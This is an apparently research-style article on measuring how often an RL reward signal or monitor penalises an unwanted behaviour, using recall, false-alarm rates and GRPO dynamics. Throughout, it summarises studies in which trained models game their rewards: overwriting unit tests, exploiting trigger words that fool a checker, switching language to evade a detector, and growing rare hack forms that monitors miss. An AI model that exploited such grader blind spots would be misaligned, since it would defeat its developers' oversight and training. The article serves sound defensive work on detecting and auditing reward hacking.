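# Measuring how often a reward signal penalises the behaviour it is meant to remove

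## What it means for a reward signal to detect a behaviour

In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained, called the policy, writes responses to a batch of prompts. A scoring procedure gives each response a number, called the reward, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This cycle repeats with new responses, often thousands of times. Developers use it to teach a model to solve problems and to remove unwanted behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing facts and writing code that cheats its tests.

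A reward signal can remove a behaviour only through the scores it assigns. If a flattering answer scores as high as a frank one, nothing in training makes flattery less common. Anyone trying to train a behaviour away therefore needs to know how often the reward signal penalises responses that show the behaviour and how often it penalises responses without it.

### From scores to updates

Most of the algorithms in use are policy-gradient methods. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reduces them to one form of equation, in which the change in the parameters is proportional to a weight multiplied by the direction that makes the sampled response more likely. A positive weight moves the model in that direction, and a negative weight moves it the opposite way, which makes the response less likely.

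The raw reward is a noisy choice of weight. Most methods first subtract a baseline, an estimate of what the policy earns on average, and use the difference, which is called the advantage. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm usually associated with the first ChatGPT, trains a second network to estimate the baseline. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without that network. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt (64 of them in the original runs) and compares each one with its siblings:

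advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose six of eight responses to a prompt get a reward of 1 and the other two get 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each successful response gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each failure about −1.73. Adding ten points to all eight rewards would not change these advantages. If all eight responses get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes no update. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards, describes this situation as common even when the checker makes no mistakes.

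### Where the scores come from

The oldest common source of reward for language models is the reward model, which learns from comparisons between pairs of responses and then gives each new response a scalar score. Developers can also have a second language model judge responses against a rubric, a written list of criteria, and return a verdict or a mark. For code, the reward can depend on whether the program passes a test suite. Developers can also add a monitor designed to detect one kind of misconduct, and lower the reward whenever it raises a flag.

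The reward in a real training run is often the sum of several components. We call each component a grader and the total the reward signal, because only the total reaches the policy. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, built a coding environment that shows the difference. A solution earns 3.0 for passing its unit tests and 0.5 for compiling, but a response can also pass without solving the problem by redefining the function that runs the tests. The test suite can't penalise this trick because the trick disables it, so any penalty has to come from a monitor that the researchers add. They use two types of monitor, a language-model judge and a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations.

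Each of these sources is a proxy for what the developers want. Lambert describes reinforcement learning as an optimiser strong enough to gain whatever score the environment allows, including score that comes from a grader's mistakes.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

An audit starts from a written rule that defines the target behaviour, the one undesired thing the reward should penalise. A person or a trusted procedure uses the rule to sort a sample of responses into those that show the behaviour and those that do not. Responses in the second group are called "clean", though they may still be wrong, rude or useless. Comparing these labels with whether the reward penalised each response gives four cells. The invented counts below are for 1,000 responses, of which 200 show the behaviour.

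| | Penalised | Not penalised |
|---|---|---|
| **Shows the target behaviour** | 160 (hits) | 40 (misses) |
| **Clean** | 80 (false alarms) | 720 (correct passes) |

Recall, or the detection rate, is the share of the top row that the reward penalises, R = 160/200 = 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of the bottom row that it penalises, F = 80/800 = 10%. Youden's index, J, is the difference R − F, which here is 0.70. A perfect detector has J = 1. A reward whose penalties are independent of the behaviour has J = 0, whatever its recall. When J is negative, the reward penalises clean responses at a higher rate than bad ones. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows in a mathematical model of GRPO that the sign of J determines whether training makes bad responses less common or more common.

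Precision is calculated down a column instead of along a row. Of the 240 penalised responses, 160 showed the behaviour, so precision is 67%. Unlike R and F, precision depends on how common the behaviour is. If only 10 responses in 1,000 show the behaviour, the same detector, with R at 80% and F at 10%, penalises 8 of those and 99 clean ones, and precision falls to about 7%. A precision figure from one sample is therefore a poor guide to precision in a sample with a different mix.

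When the reward also grades other things, a penalty can count as a "false alarm" even if it is deserved. Suppose the target behaviour is overwriting the tests, and the test suite is the whole reward. Honest programs that fail their tests deserve to score zero, but they count towards F because they are clean. If overwriting always works and 60% of honest attempts fail, then R = 0, F = 60% and J = −0.6. The negative J accurately describes the incentive, since cheating earns a higher average reward than an honest attempt.

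### The opposite polarity in work on verifiable rewards

Much of the best evidence on reward errors comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program compares a final answer with a key or runs a set of tests. Researchers in that field treat the checker as a detector of good responses, so their "false positive" is a bad response that the checker accepted and rewarded. In the table above, that is a miss. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, define the term this way, as do Rad and colleagues and Gupta and Joshi. For Wong and colleagues, whose monitors look for misconduct, the false-positive rate is instead a false-alarm rate.

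| Term in RLVR papers | What it counts | Equivalent here |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | Incorrect responses that the checker accepts | Miss rate, 1 − R |
| False-negative rate | Correct responses that the checker rejects | False-alarm rate, F |
| Recall, true-positive rate | Correct responses that the checker accepts | 1 − F |
| Youden's index, J | 1 minus both error rates | J, unchanged |

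On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Gupta and Joshi report a language-model verifier with 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives. If the target behaviour is giving a wrong final answer, the verifier has a recall of 66.4%, a false-alarm rate of 16.2% and a J of 0.50. A reader who mistook the verifier's false negatives for missed wrong answers would calculate a recall of 83.8%, about 17 points too high. J would not reveal the mistake, because it is the same under either reading. For a rule-based checker on the same problems, the survey reports 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, which gives perfect recall, a false-alarm rate of 10.4% and a J of 0.90.

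The translation gives the detection rate for wrong answers in general. A wrong answer may come from an arithmetic slip, a guess or a deliberate trick. A checker that catches two thirds of all wrong answers may catch nearly all the slips and none of the tricks. A published false-positive rate therefore can't be used as the miss rate for one behaviour unless the sample contained only that behaviour.

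Denominators can also cause confusion. Cai and colleagues cite an analysis in which more than 38% of the responses that a rule-based system marked incorrect were correct. One caption in their paper presents the figure as a false-negative rate, but its denominator is the rejected responses. It therefore gives the precision of the rejections, about 62%, and does not determine F, the share of correct responses that are rejected. If the checker rejects every wrong answer and the policy gets 900 of 1,000 problems right, 61 wrongful rejections produce the 38%, and F is about 7%. If the policy gets 500 right, it takes 306 wrongful rejections, and F is 61%.

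### What counts as "penalised"

Some graders give a yes-or-no result, such as a failed test or a monitor's flag, and an auditor can count those penalties directly. Other graders return a number, so someone has to decide which numbers amount to a penalty.

One way to decide whether a signal has detected a behaviour is to set a threshold on its score. In the experiments of Wong and colleagues, the probe returns a score between 0 and 1 and the judge a score from 0 to 10. The researchers turn each score into a flag by choosing the cut-off that flags 5% of clean validation responses. This fixes the false-alarm rate F on the validation data, but not the recall R. Changing the cut-off would move both rates in the same direction, and a monitor that flags everything has a recall of 100%, so a recall figure is close to meaningless without its false-alarm rate.

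Thresholds suit reward models less well. *DeepSeekMath* notes that reward models typically learn from comparisons between responses to the same question. Nothing in this training makes a score of 1.4 mean the same thing on two different prompts, so it is natural to test detection by comparison too. A response with the target behaviour counts as penalised if it scores lower than a clean response to the same prompt, and recall is the share of pairs in which this happens. A reward that scores at random reaches 50%, so 50% means no detection.

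Under GRPO, the policy is trained on the advantage rather than the raw score, so a response is penalised when it scores below the average of the group sampled for its prompt. The same score can therefore be penalised in one group and rewarded in another. In a second environment that Wong and colleagues built, the policy answers patients who suggest their own diagnosis, and half of the suggestions are wrong. An answer that agrees with the physician's reference scores 1.0, and a sycophantic answer, which is incorrect and agrees with the patient, scores 0.5. If a group of eight has six correct answers and two sycophantic ones, the mean is 0.875, so training makes the sycophantic answers rarer. On a harder question, the group might have one correct answer, two sycophantic ones and five that are wrong in some other way and score 0. The mean is then 0.25, so training makes the sycophantic answers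 more common.

A flag can also fail because the deduction is too small. Suppose the monitor in the coding environment subtracts 1.0 from a response that overwrote the tests. The response keeps at least 2.0, while honest attempts that compile but fail their tests earn 0.5. In a group made up mostly of such failures, the cheating response still scores above the group average. Or suppose all eight responses cheat and the monitor flags all eight. The grader's recall is perfect, but the rewards are equal, so the update is zero. If the monitor flags only seven, and those receive a reward of 0 while the eighth receives 1, the eighth gets an advantage of about +2.6. Recall therefore has to be calculated on the summed reward as well as on each grader, because the monitor's flags alone don't show these effects.

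*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) derives the link between a below-average score and a fall in probability for a simplified policy with a single prompt and exact gradients. The pressure on a response has two parts. The first is the response's own probability times its advantage, scaled by a positive constant, which is negative whenever the response scores below the policy's average. The second comes from the other responses, in proportion to how closely their features resemble its own. So a penalised response generally becomes less likely, but it can become more likely if the reward scores enough similar responses highly. This may happen to a sycophantic answer that the reward marks down if the reward misses several similar answers.

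### Why overall accuracy is not a detection rate

Developers who choose a reward model usually look at its ranking accuracy, the share of test comparisons in which the preferred response outscores every rejected one. High accuracy does not show that the model detects a particular behaviour. Suppose that five of 100 comparisons set a sycophantic answer against a frank one, and the other 95 test qualities such as correctness and clarity. A reward model that scores the sycophantic answer higher in all five, but ranks the other 95 correctly, has 95% accuracy. So does a model that detects sycophancy in all five but ranks five of the others wrongly. Training on the first model's scores will teach sycophancy.

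The arithmetic for single responses is the same. If a share p of responses shows the behaviour, then

accuracy = p × R + (1 − p) × (1 − F)

and when p is small the first term hardly counts. At p = 5%, an accuracy of 95% fits a reward that never penalises anything (R = 0, F = 0, J = 0). It also fits one that catches every instance at the price of a 5.3% false-alarm rate, with a J of about 0.95. Shang and colleagues object to ranking accuracy on a related ground, that it treats every incorrect ranking as equally harmful. When they weighted the errors by their likely effect on training, the resulting scores typically tracked the trained model's performance better, though in some cases still weakly.

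*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two language-model judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, with almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks (87.9% and 88.5% on RewardBench 2, 74.1% and 74.7% on HelpSteer3, and 65.2% and 65.1% on PPE-Preference). Each judge then supplied the reward for training the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving in outside evaluations while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. The benchmark scores had not shown this difference between the judges. The paper attributes it to their reasoning. On RewardBench 2, 36.7% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts rested on a rationale that did not match the reference, such as praise for bullet points where the real difference was empathy, compared with 20.1% for Qwen3-14B. The study tested only one pair of judges and one policy, and did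 not measure recall on any single behaviour, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) concludes that a good accuracy score is necessary for this kind of training but not sufficient. A reward signal with 88.5% accuracy gets 11.5% of comparisons wrong, so if a behaviour appears in one comparison out of ten, the signal could get all of those comparisons wrong.

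## How high the detection rate must be for training to reduce the behaviour

A reward signal can miss many instances of a behaviour and still make it rarer. Under GRPO, responses with the behaviour only have to score lower, on average, than clean responses to the same prompt. The recall required depends mainly on the false-alarm rate and on how much the behaviour raises the rest of the reward, so an auditor can calculate it before labelling any responses.

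### When the detector is the whole reward

Suppose a response gets a reward of 0 if the detector penalises it and 1 otherwise. The average reward is 1 − F for clean responses and 1 − R for responses with the target behaviour, a difference of R − F = J. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, so the average advantage of a clean response exceeds that of one with the behaviour by J/σ. Because each reward is 0 or 1, σ = √(q(1 − q)), where q = 1 − F − Jp is the average reward across all responses to a prompt and p is the probability that the policy shows the behaviour on that prompt.

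Rad and colleagues turn this gap into a rate of change. Their simplest model of a policy has one adjustable number, z, and p is the logistic function of z, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The average GRPO update lowers z in proportion to p(1 − p) × J/σ. The factor p(1 − p) is small when either kind of response is rare, because there is then little to compare. Moving z changes p by another factor of p(1 − p), since the curve is flat near both ends. With a learning rate η, the result is

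dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

Every factor apart from J is positive, so the behaviour becomes rarer when J is above zero and more common when it is below zero. A recall of 30% is enough if the false-alarm rate is 5%, while a recall of 90% is too low if the false-alarm rate is 95%. The size of J affects how quickly the behaviour changes. As a rule of thumb, Rad and colleagues expect training at J = 0.5 to need about twice as many steps as training with a perfect detector.

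The squared terms make rare behaviours slow to remove. For a detector with R = 80% and F = 10%, the right-hand side is about −0.042η when the behaviour appears in 20% of responses. At 1% it is about −0.00022η, which is about 190 times smaller. A rare behaviour also spreads slowly at first when J is negative, so a reward that encourages it can look harmless for a long time.

To test the equation, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs. The target behaviour was writing a program that failed its tests. They randomly flipped the true test results to produce chosen values of R and F. Each setting had five runs, and training lasted 1,410 steps on 10,239 problems. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

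| Recall, R | False-alarm rate, F | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 80% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 40% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The model improved when J was positive, barely changed when J was zero and lost almost all its ability when J was −0.1. Some of that loss may have occurred because responses over the length limit scored zero regardless of quality, which would have added false alarms and lowered J further. The runs stopped after two passes through the data, so they show that learning is slower at lower J, but not that every run with a positive J would eventually reach 20.8%.

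Two of the settings have the same J of 0.3. In these, the detector that caught every wrong program but rejected 70% of correct ones produced a better model than the one that raised no false alarms but missed 70% of wrong programs. Rad and colleagues conclude that misses are the more dangerous error. They connect the difference to their result for late training, but that result favours the detector with no false alarms. As p approaches zero, it falls in proportion to 1/t² (where t is training time) if there are no false alarms, and only to 1/t if there are some.

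Our own calculation from the equation gives a better explanation. At the start of this experiment, when about 87% of programs were wrong, σ is 0.19 for the detector with many false alarms and 0.44 for the one with many misses, so the detector with false alarms reduces wrong programs about 2.3 times as fast. The two detectors work equally fast at p = 50%, and at p = 5% the one with many misses works about 3.7 times as fast. In this model, then, false alarms slow the reduction of a rare behaviour more than misses do at equal J. The better reason to worry about misses is that a policy can learn to produce them, which cannot happen when the flips are random.

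Many developers also add a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from a reference model, usually the model before training. Rad and colleagues show that p then settles at an intermediate level instead of going to 0 or 1. If J is positive, that level is below the reference model's rate of the behaviour and moves closer to zero as J rises or the KL penalty weakens. With a KL penalty, a weak detector can therefore leave more of the behaviour than a stronger one would, however long training lasts.

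### When the behaviour also earns task reward

In most training runs the detector supplies only part of the reward. Let g be the extra task reward that the behaviour earns compared with an average clean response, and let L be the amount the reward signal deducts when the detector flags a response. A response with the behaviour gains g and loses L × R on average, while a clean response loses L × F. The behaviour earns less than a clean response only if

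R − F > g/L

If g is zero, this reduces to the earlier condition that J must be positive. If g is larger than L, no detector is good enough.

If g = 0.3, L = 1 and F = 0.05, recall must exceed 0.35. If an audit finds a recall of 0.60, then by that estimate the behaviour earns 0.25 less than a clean response, and the reward passes.

Suppose the behaviour comes in two forms. Form A makes up 90% of cases, with a recall of 0.65, and form B makes up the other 10%, with a recall of 0.15. The pooled recall is 0.9 × 0.65 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.60, as the audit found. But compared with a clean response, form A earns 0.30 less and form B earns 0.20 more.

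In a simple mathematical model, 20% of responses show the behaviour at the start, 18% in form A and 2% in form B. Each step multiplies the share of each kind of response by an exponential function of its advantage, then rescales the shares to add up to one. Rad and colleagues derive this rule for a version of GRPO in which a KL term keeps each new policy close to the previous one. With a step size of 0.1 and no division by the standard deviation, the shares change as follows.

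| Step | Form A | Form B | Total | Pooled recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.0% | 2.0% | 20.0% | 0.60 |
| 50 | 4.5% | 6.1% | 10.6% | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.9% | 15.4% | 16.4% | 0.18 |
| 200 | 0.0% | 57.7% | 57.7% | 0.15 |
| 300 | 0.0% | 91.0% | 91.0% | 0.15 |

For the first 50 steps training seems to work, because form A disappears faster than form B grows. The total of the two forms reaches its minimum just after step 50, when pooled recall drops to the threshold of 0.35, and then climbs well past its starting level. Recall drops because the mix of forms changes, while the detector stays the same.

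Plain GRPO takes longer to amplify a rare form because its updates carry an extra factor of the form's own probability. The research group Geodesic illustrates this with a toy policy that can either solve a task faithfully or hack it. The faithful solution works 80% of the time, and the hack always works. If both start out equally likely, training leads to the hack. If the hack starts out rare, the policy first learns the faithful solution and moves to the hack only after many more steps. When Geodesic replaced the exact gradient with small samples of responses, some runs reached the hack early from starting points that had led to the faithful solution under the exact gradient. Under the same update rule, form B would shrink at first in our example, and a short run might end before it recovered. Whether that happened would depend largely on chance, so it is a poor basis for passing a reward.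 Both models have only three options, and training a language model may not follow them closely.

A larger penalty L can make up for low recall, up to a point. Form B has a J of 0.10, so L would have to exceed 3 to make form B's expected reward lower than a clean response's. False alarms would then lower the average reward of clean responses by 0.15 instead of 0.05. If recall on some form is no higher than the false-alarm rate, increasing L doesn't help.

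### A check against known reward sizes

We can check the inequality against the test-overwriting loophole that Wong and colleagues studied, because every reward size is known. In one set of experiments with this loophole, researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on 992 LeetCode problems for 200 steps, using three random seeds per setting. They counted a response as a hack if its code failed the real tests but passed the tests it had written to replace them.

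Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of responses. With no countermeasure, it found the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps in every run, and the trained models hacked 79% of the time. The researchers then used several monitors to flag hacks, and deducted 3.0 from each flagged response, the same amount a response earns for passing the tests. A perfect monitor reduced hacking to about 0%. When the researchers flipped some of its verdicts to reduce its accuracy to 90%, hacking averaged 15%. With a probe that judged only 80% of responses correctly during training, hacking was 0%.

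The following arithmetic is ours, not the experimenters'. Before any deduction a hack earns the full 3.5, and an honest attempt earns 0.5, plus 3.0 if it is correct. If a share s of honest attempts is correct, they average 0.5 + 3.0s, so g = 3.0 × (1 − s). L is also 3.0, and the inequality becomes

R − F > 1 − s

J has to exceed the failure rate of honest attempts. The model solved about 20% of the training problems at the start, so J had to exceed 0.80. If the flips fell equally on hacks and clean responses, the 90%-accurate monitor had a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, so its J was exactly 0.80. One of the three runs learned to hack, and if the other two stayed near zero, its hacking rate must have been about 45%.

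The experimenters reached a similar diagnosis of the failed run. Once hacks made up about a fifth of responses, the average hack earned 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8, while a typical failed attempt earned 0.5. They proposed raising the deduction to 4.0, which would reduce the average hack's reward to −0.10. On a problem that the model never solves, even a perfect monitor with the original deduction only reduces a hack's reward to that of an honest failure. The larger deduction lowers the required J on such problems from 1 to 0.75.

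The inequality predicted the results less well for the weaker monitors. A monitor with 70% accuracy has a J of about 0.40, so hacking should have been strongly rewarded. Yet the only penalised run that ended with more than 20% hacking was the one with the 90%-accurate monitor. The low starting rate may explain this. At 0.09% of 256 responses per step, the policy produces about one hack every four steps, and a monitor that misses 30% of them lets one through about every 14 steps. That may be too few for hacking to start spreading within 200 steps. The inequality shows whether the reward favours hacking, but how soon training visibly changes the hacking rate also depends heavily on the starting rate.

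Accuracy is also a misleading summary of the probe. No probe run with a penalty contained more than three hacks among roughly 51,200 responses, so the probe's 80% accuracy is almost entirely the share of clean responses it did not flag. This implies a false-alarm rate of about 20% but does not determine recall. If recall was close to 100%, J was again about 0.80, but the probe's errors were nearly all false alarms.

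Suppose a GRPO group of 16 responses contains one hack and 15 honest failures. If the monitor misses the hack, the hack earns 3.5 while the others earn 0.5, which gives it an advantage of about +3.9. If the monitor catches the hack, all 16 responses earn 0.5 and every advantage is zero. In groups like this, each miss pushes the policy towards hacking, but a catch doesn't push it back.

The experimenters suggest another explanation, that the probe responds to early signs of hacking as well as to hacks. They label a correct solution as clean even if it also overwrites the tests. A probe that flags such solutions has lower measured accuracy, but it discourages the behaviour from which hacks develop. The probe runs contained at most ten attempts to overwrite the tests, which is consistent with this explanation. However, with three seeds per setting, the difference between one failed run and none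 could easily be due to chance.

False alarms reduced how much the models learned about coding. Models trained with a perfect monitor solved more problems than a model trained without the loophole, but performance fell as the monitors became less accurate. The correlation between monitor accuracy and final performance was 0.75 across the penalty runs. A language-model judge caught about 85–95% of hacks, but its overall accuracy during training was only about 50%. Penalties based on its judgements still limited hacking, but the models learned much less about coding. Discarding flagged responses instead of penalising them kept performance about 2.3 points higher at the same monitor accuracy, but hacking rose above 20% in four runs, compared with one run with penalties.

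### Random and systematic misses

The two-form example depends on a difference in recall that the policy can act on. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) makes this idea precise by distinguishing random errors from systematic ones. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the response is good or bad, and systematic if it also depends on some other feature of the prompt or response, such as a keyword or a format. A policy can't learn to cause random misses, but it can learn to produce the feature that causes systematic ones, and the miss rate then rises during training.

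The researchers tested both kinds of error on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B. Training with a perfect checker raised accuracy from about 20% to about 90%. Moderate random errors slowed training, but accuracy ended at a similar level. The researchers also made the checker accept any response that contained a particular word, even if the answer was wrong. According to Gupta and Joshi's compilation of the study's results, accuracy was 85.6% with a clean checker, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python".

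The policy could earn unlimited reward by using either word, so the difference lies in the rest of the response. The policy trained on "Certainly" opened with that word, then worked through the sum, mostly correctly. The policy trained on "python" started writing code-like text and made up the output. Egashira and colleagues measure this effect using "conditional advantage", the average advantage a perfect checker would give to responses containing the trigger. It is positive if those responses are better than average and negative if they are worse.

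They repeated the experiment with many three-token sequences as triggers. Common triggers with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. Common triggers with a positive conditional advantage led to a plateau, because the policy soon earned full reward on nearly every response. Rare triggers with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct answers and also ended in a plateau, while rare triggers with a negative one faded away. Similarly, in Geodesic's model, when two options earn the same reward, the one that starts out more common takes over.

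Detecting the behaviour only some of the time can be enough to prevent it. Gupta and Joshi note that the policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. Behaviour that was detected 50% of the time still earned some reward, but correct answers earned more.

A checker with a lower initial error rate can still produce a worse model. In another test, Egashira and colleagues made the checker accept wrong answers within a fixed distance of the right one. Accuracy stopped improving but did not collapse. They then made it accept only the wrong answers on one side of the right one, halving the range. This checker made strictly fewer mistakes at the start but produced worse models, especially for OLMo3-7B, probably because the policy learned to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

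Systematic false alarms did less damage but changed the policy in odd ways. One checker rejected every correct answer written in English, so its false-alarm rate began near 100%. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers. Both then improved at arithmetic. A developer who looked only at the accuracy curve would have seen a delay and missed the change of language.

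### Why some studies find noise harmless and others find collapse

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye trained Qwen3-8B on short Python problems while corrupting the test results (*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, 2026). With error rates of up to 20%, the average share of tests passed late in training was within one percentage point of the run with uncorrupted results. At 30%, it was about two points lower than in that run. The confidence intervals are wider than these gaps (from −2.9 to +1.8 points at 20%), and the researchers say their results do not establish an error rate that training can tolerate in general.

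The type of corruption matters. In their main experiment, Plesner and colleagues reversed the results for a whole group of responses at once, which flipped the sign of every advantage in the group. If this happens in 20% of groups, the average update still points in the right direction and keeps 60% of its size. When they instead reversed the results of individual responses at a rate of 10%, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole groups at the same rate and 0.900 without noise. Most of these comparisons rest on one or two seeds. They also redrew the errors each time a problem came up, so no blind spot lasted long enough for the policy to learn it.

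They also replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. The policy reached 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then declined while the judge's scores kept rising. This pattern is consistent with a systematic miss, but with one run per judge, the experiment doesn't identify the cause.

Gupta and Joshi also find, across the studies they surveyed, that the outcome depends more on whether the policy can find and reproduce an error than on how often the error occurs. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without noise. Zhu and Kang, who call noisy data "destructive", used the model's own wrong answers as the answer key. When every label was wrong, the model lost an average of 9.8 points over five benchmarks.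 Zhao and colleagues trained a policy against a judge that accepted empty phrases typical of the start of an argument, and 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". These studies differ on how harmful noise is largely because they tested different errors. Methods that correct the gradient using known error rates assume random errors, so they offer little assurance against a blind spot.

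Some results fit the equation less well. In the experiments by Lv and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of questions had reversed rewards. J was 0.4, so the equation predicts slower learning but no collapse. El Mansouri and colleagues found that random flips alone lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. Their runs had a fixed length, but longer training might not have recovered the loss, because they also used a KL penalty, which makes the final level depend on J. The range of models is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

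A systematic miss is not always exploitable. Zhang and colleagues trained on programming problems whose tests accepted some wrong programs. This inflated the training reward but did not reduce accuracy on held-out problems, and the share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 800 steps. Also, a model too weak to produce the trigger can't benefit from it.

The survey's conclusion is partly circular. Gupta and Joshi call a miss exploitable if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it, so exploitable misses would be expected to do the most harm. The claim becomes useful if an auditor can identify such misses before training. In the arithmetic experiments, the loss of accuracy tracked the trigger's frequency multiplied by its conditional advantage, both of which Egashira and colleagues had estimated from the untrained model's responses. For an undesired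 behaviour, an auditor can similarly sample responses from the policy, sort the instances by form, and compare R − F with g/L for each form, estimating recall separately even for a form that makes up 2% of responses.

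## Estimating recall and false alarms from labelled responses

R and F are easy to calculate from labelled responses, but choosing the responses poorly or labelling them carelessly can shift either rate by tens of percentage points. Medical researchers face the same problem when they assess diagnostic tests, and many of the methods come from their work. They call recall "sensitivity" and 1 − F "specificity".

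### Writing the labelling rule

A one-line definition is rarely enough for a labelling rule. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark that draws on eleven public datasets of reward hacking, defines sycophancy as agreeing with the user's opinion or mirroring the user's framing "regardless of factual correctness". Labellers can apply that definition to obvious cases but have to guess at others, such as a response that agrees with a user who is right, or one that praises the user's reasoning and then corrects the conclusion.

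The auditor should settle borderline cases in writing, with an example of each, before the main round of labelling. Two people can find these cases by labelling about 50 responses separately, then discussing every disagreement and revising the rule. The estimate should exclude those 50 responses because the labellers have already discussed them.

Labellers also need enough information to apply the rule. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied a commercial agent that takes food and drink orders over several turns of conversation. The agent's built-in judge did moderately well on faults visible in a single reply, such as an answer in the wrong language, but missed nearly all the faults that depended on earlier turns, such as losing track of which order the customer was confirming. A labeller who saw only the last reply would have missed those faults too.

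Detection can differ between forms of the same behaviour, so the rule should name those forms and labellers should record which one they see. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) reports that models detect coding hacks more reliably when they leave a visible trace, such as an edited test file, than when they satisfy the letter of a specification but miss its purpose.

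### Choosing the responses

Only a random sample of on-policy responses, meaning responses from the model being trained, reliably has the same mix of forms of the behaviour as training. When the behaviour is rare, an auditor has to label many responses to find enough cases. At a rate of 1%, finding 200 cases takes about 20,000 labels. At 0.09%, the starting rate in the coding runs of Wong and colleagues, it would have taken more than 220,000.

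Auditors often write examples themselves or instruct a model to misbehave. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes this choice for agents that carry out machine-learning research. The agents rarely cheated when their instructions forbade it, and then only in a few ways, so the researchers inserted cheating into 128 transcripts and added 41 transcripts with natural cases. Insertion let them control the type and position of each hack and know which commands belonged to it.

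However, such examples show what the auditor expects the behaviour to look like. They may be more blatant than the behaviour the policy produces, which would inflate recall. They may also differ from clean responses in length or style, and a reward that penalises those differences would appear to detect the behaviour. Contrastive pairs, covered in the next section, reduce this second problem.

Clean responses can also be too easy. If the behaviour is sycophancy, a clean sample of blunt corrections will give a low false-alarm rate, but the policy will also write polite answers that agree with users who are right, and the signal may penalise those by mistake. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) describes the same effect in medical studies that recruit patients and healthy controls separately. The patients tend to be unusually sick and the controls unusually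 healthy, which raises both measured sensitivity and specificity. The paper cites a review of 184 studies in which this design overestimated diagnostic performance threefold compared with studies that recruited everyone together.

Past incidents supply realistic cases, but they over-represent forms of the behaviour that users or existing monitors already catch, because somebody had to notice each one. If the reward's own flags revealed an incident, counting it as a hit is circular. Auditors who combine sources should record where each response came from and calculate recall separately for each source. If recall differs greatly between written and natural cases, that is a reason to trust only the natural ones, even if there are few of them.

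### Labelling blind to the reward

Labellers should not see the reward, any grader's verdict or the source of the response. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment in which 410 annotators sorted quotes from community discussions into themes, some of them with labels suggested by a language model. The suggestions did not make the annotators faster, but they often adopted them, which changed the distribution of labels. Evaluating language models against these labels raised the models' measured performance significantly. An audit in which labellers check a judge's verdicts would probably overstate the judge's recall in the same way.

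Blinded annotators can still get help from a model. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of multilingual annotation, showed annotators the model's outputs only after they had recorded their own judgement. Several times, the model had correctly identified examples they had missed. If auditors do this, the model should be unrelated to the graders they are testing. Auditors should also choose the score that counts as a penalty before they see the labels, since a threshold chosen to fit a small sample makes the detector look better than it is.

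At least two people should label part of the sample independently. Raw agreement is a poor measure for a rare behaviour. Suppose two labellers each mark 10 of 500 responses as showing the behaviour, but only five of these are the same. They agree on 490 responses, or 98%, yet each confirms only half of the other's cases. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

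Here chance agreement is 0.02² + 0.98² = 0.961, so kappa is about 0.49. A recall estimate based on either labeller's ten cases would depend heavily on who did the labelling.

Very high agreement can also be uninformative. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026), Xin collected human labels for 5,556 answers to mathematics problems. Two annotators independently labelled 200 of them and agreed on every one. Xin notes that this is unusual for a task with ambiguous cases and recommends repeating the double labelling with a blinded protocol. Agreement among models is even weaker evidence. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), Kohli found that nine language-model judges carried about as much information as 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items; if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

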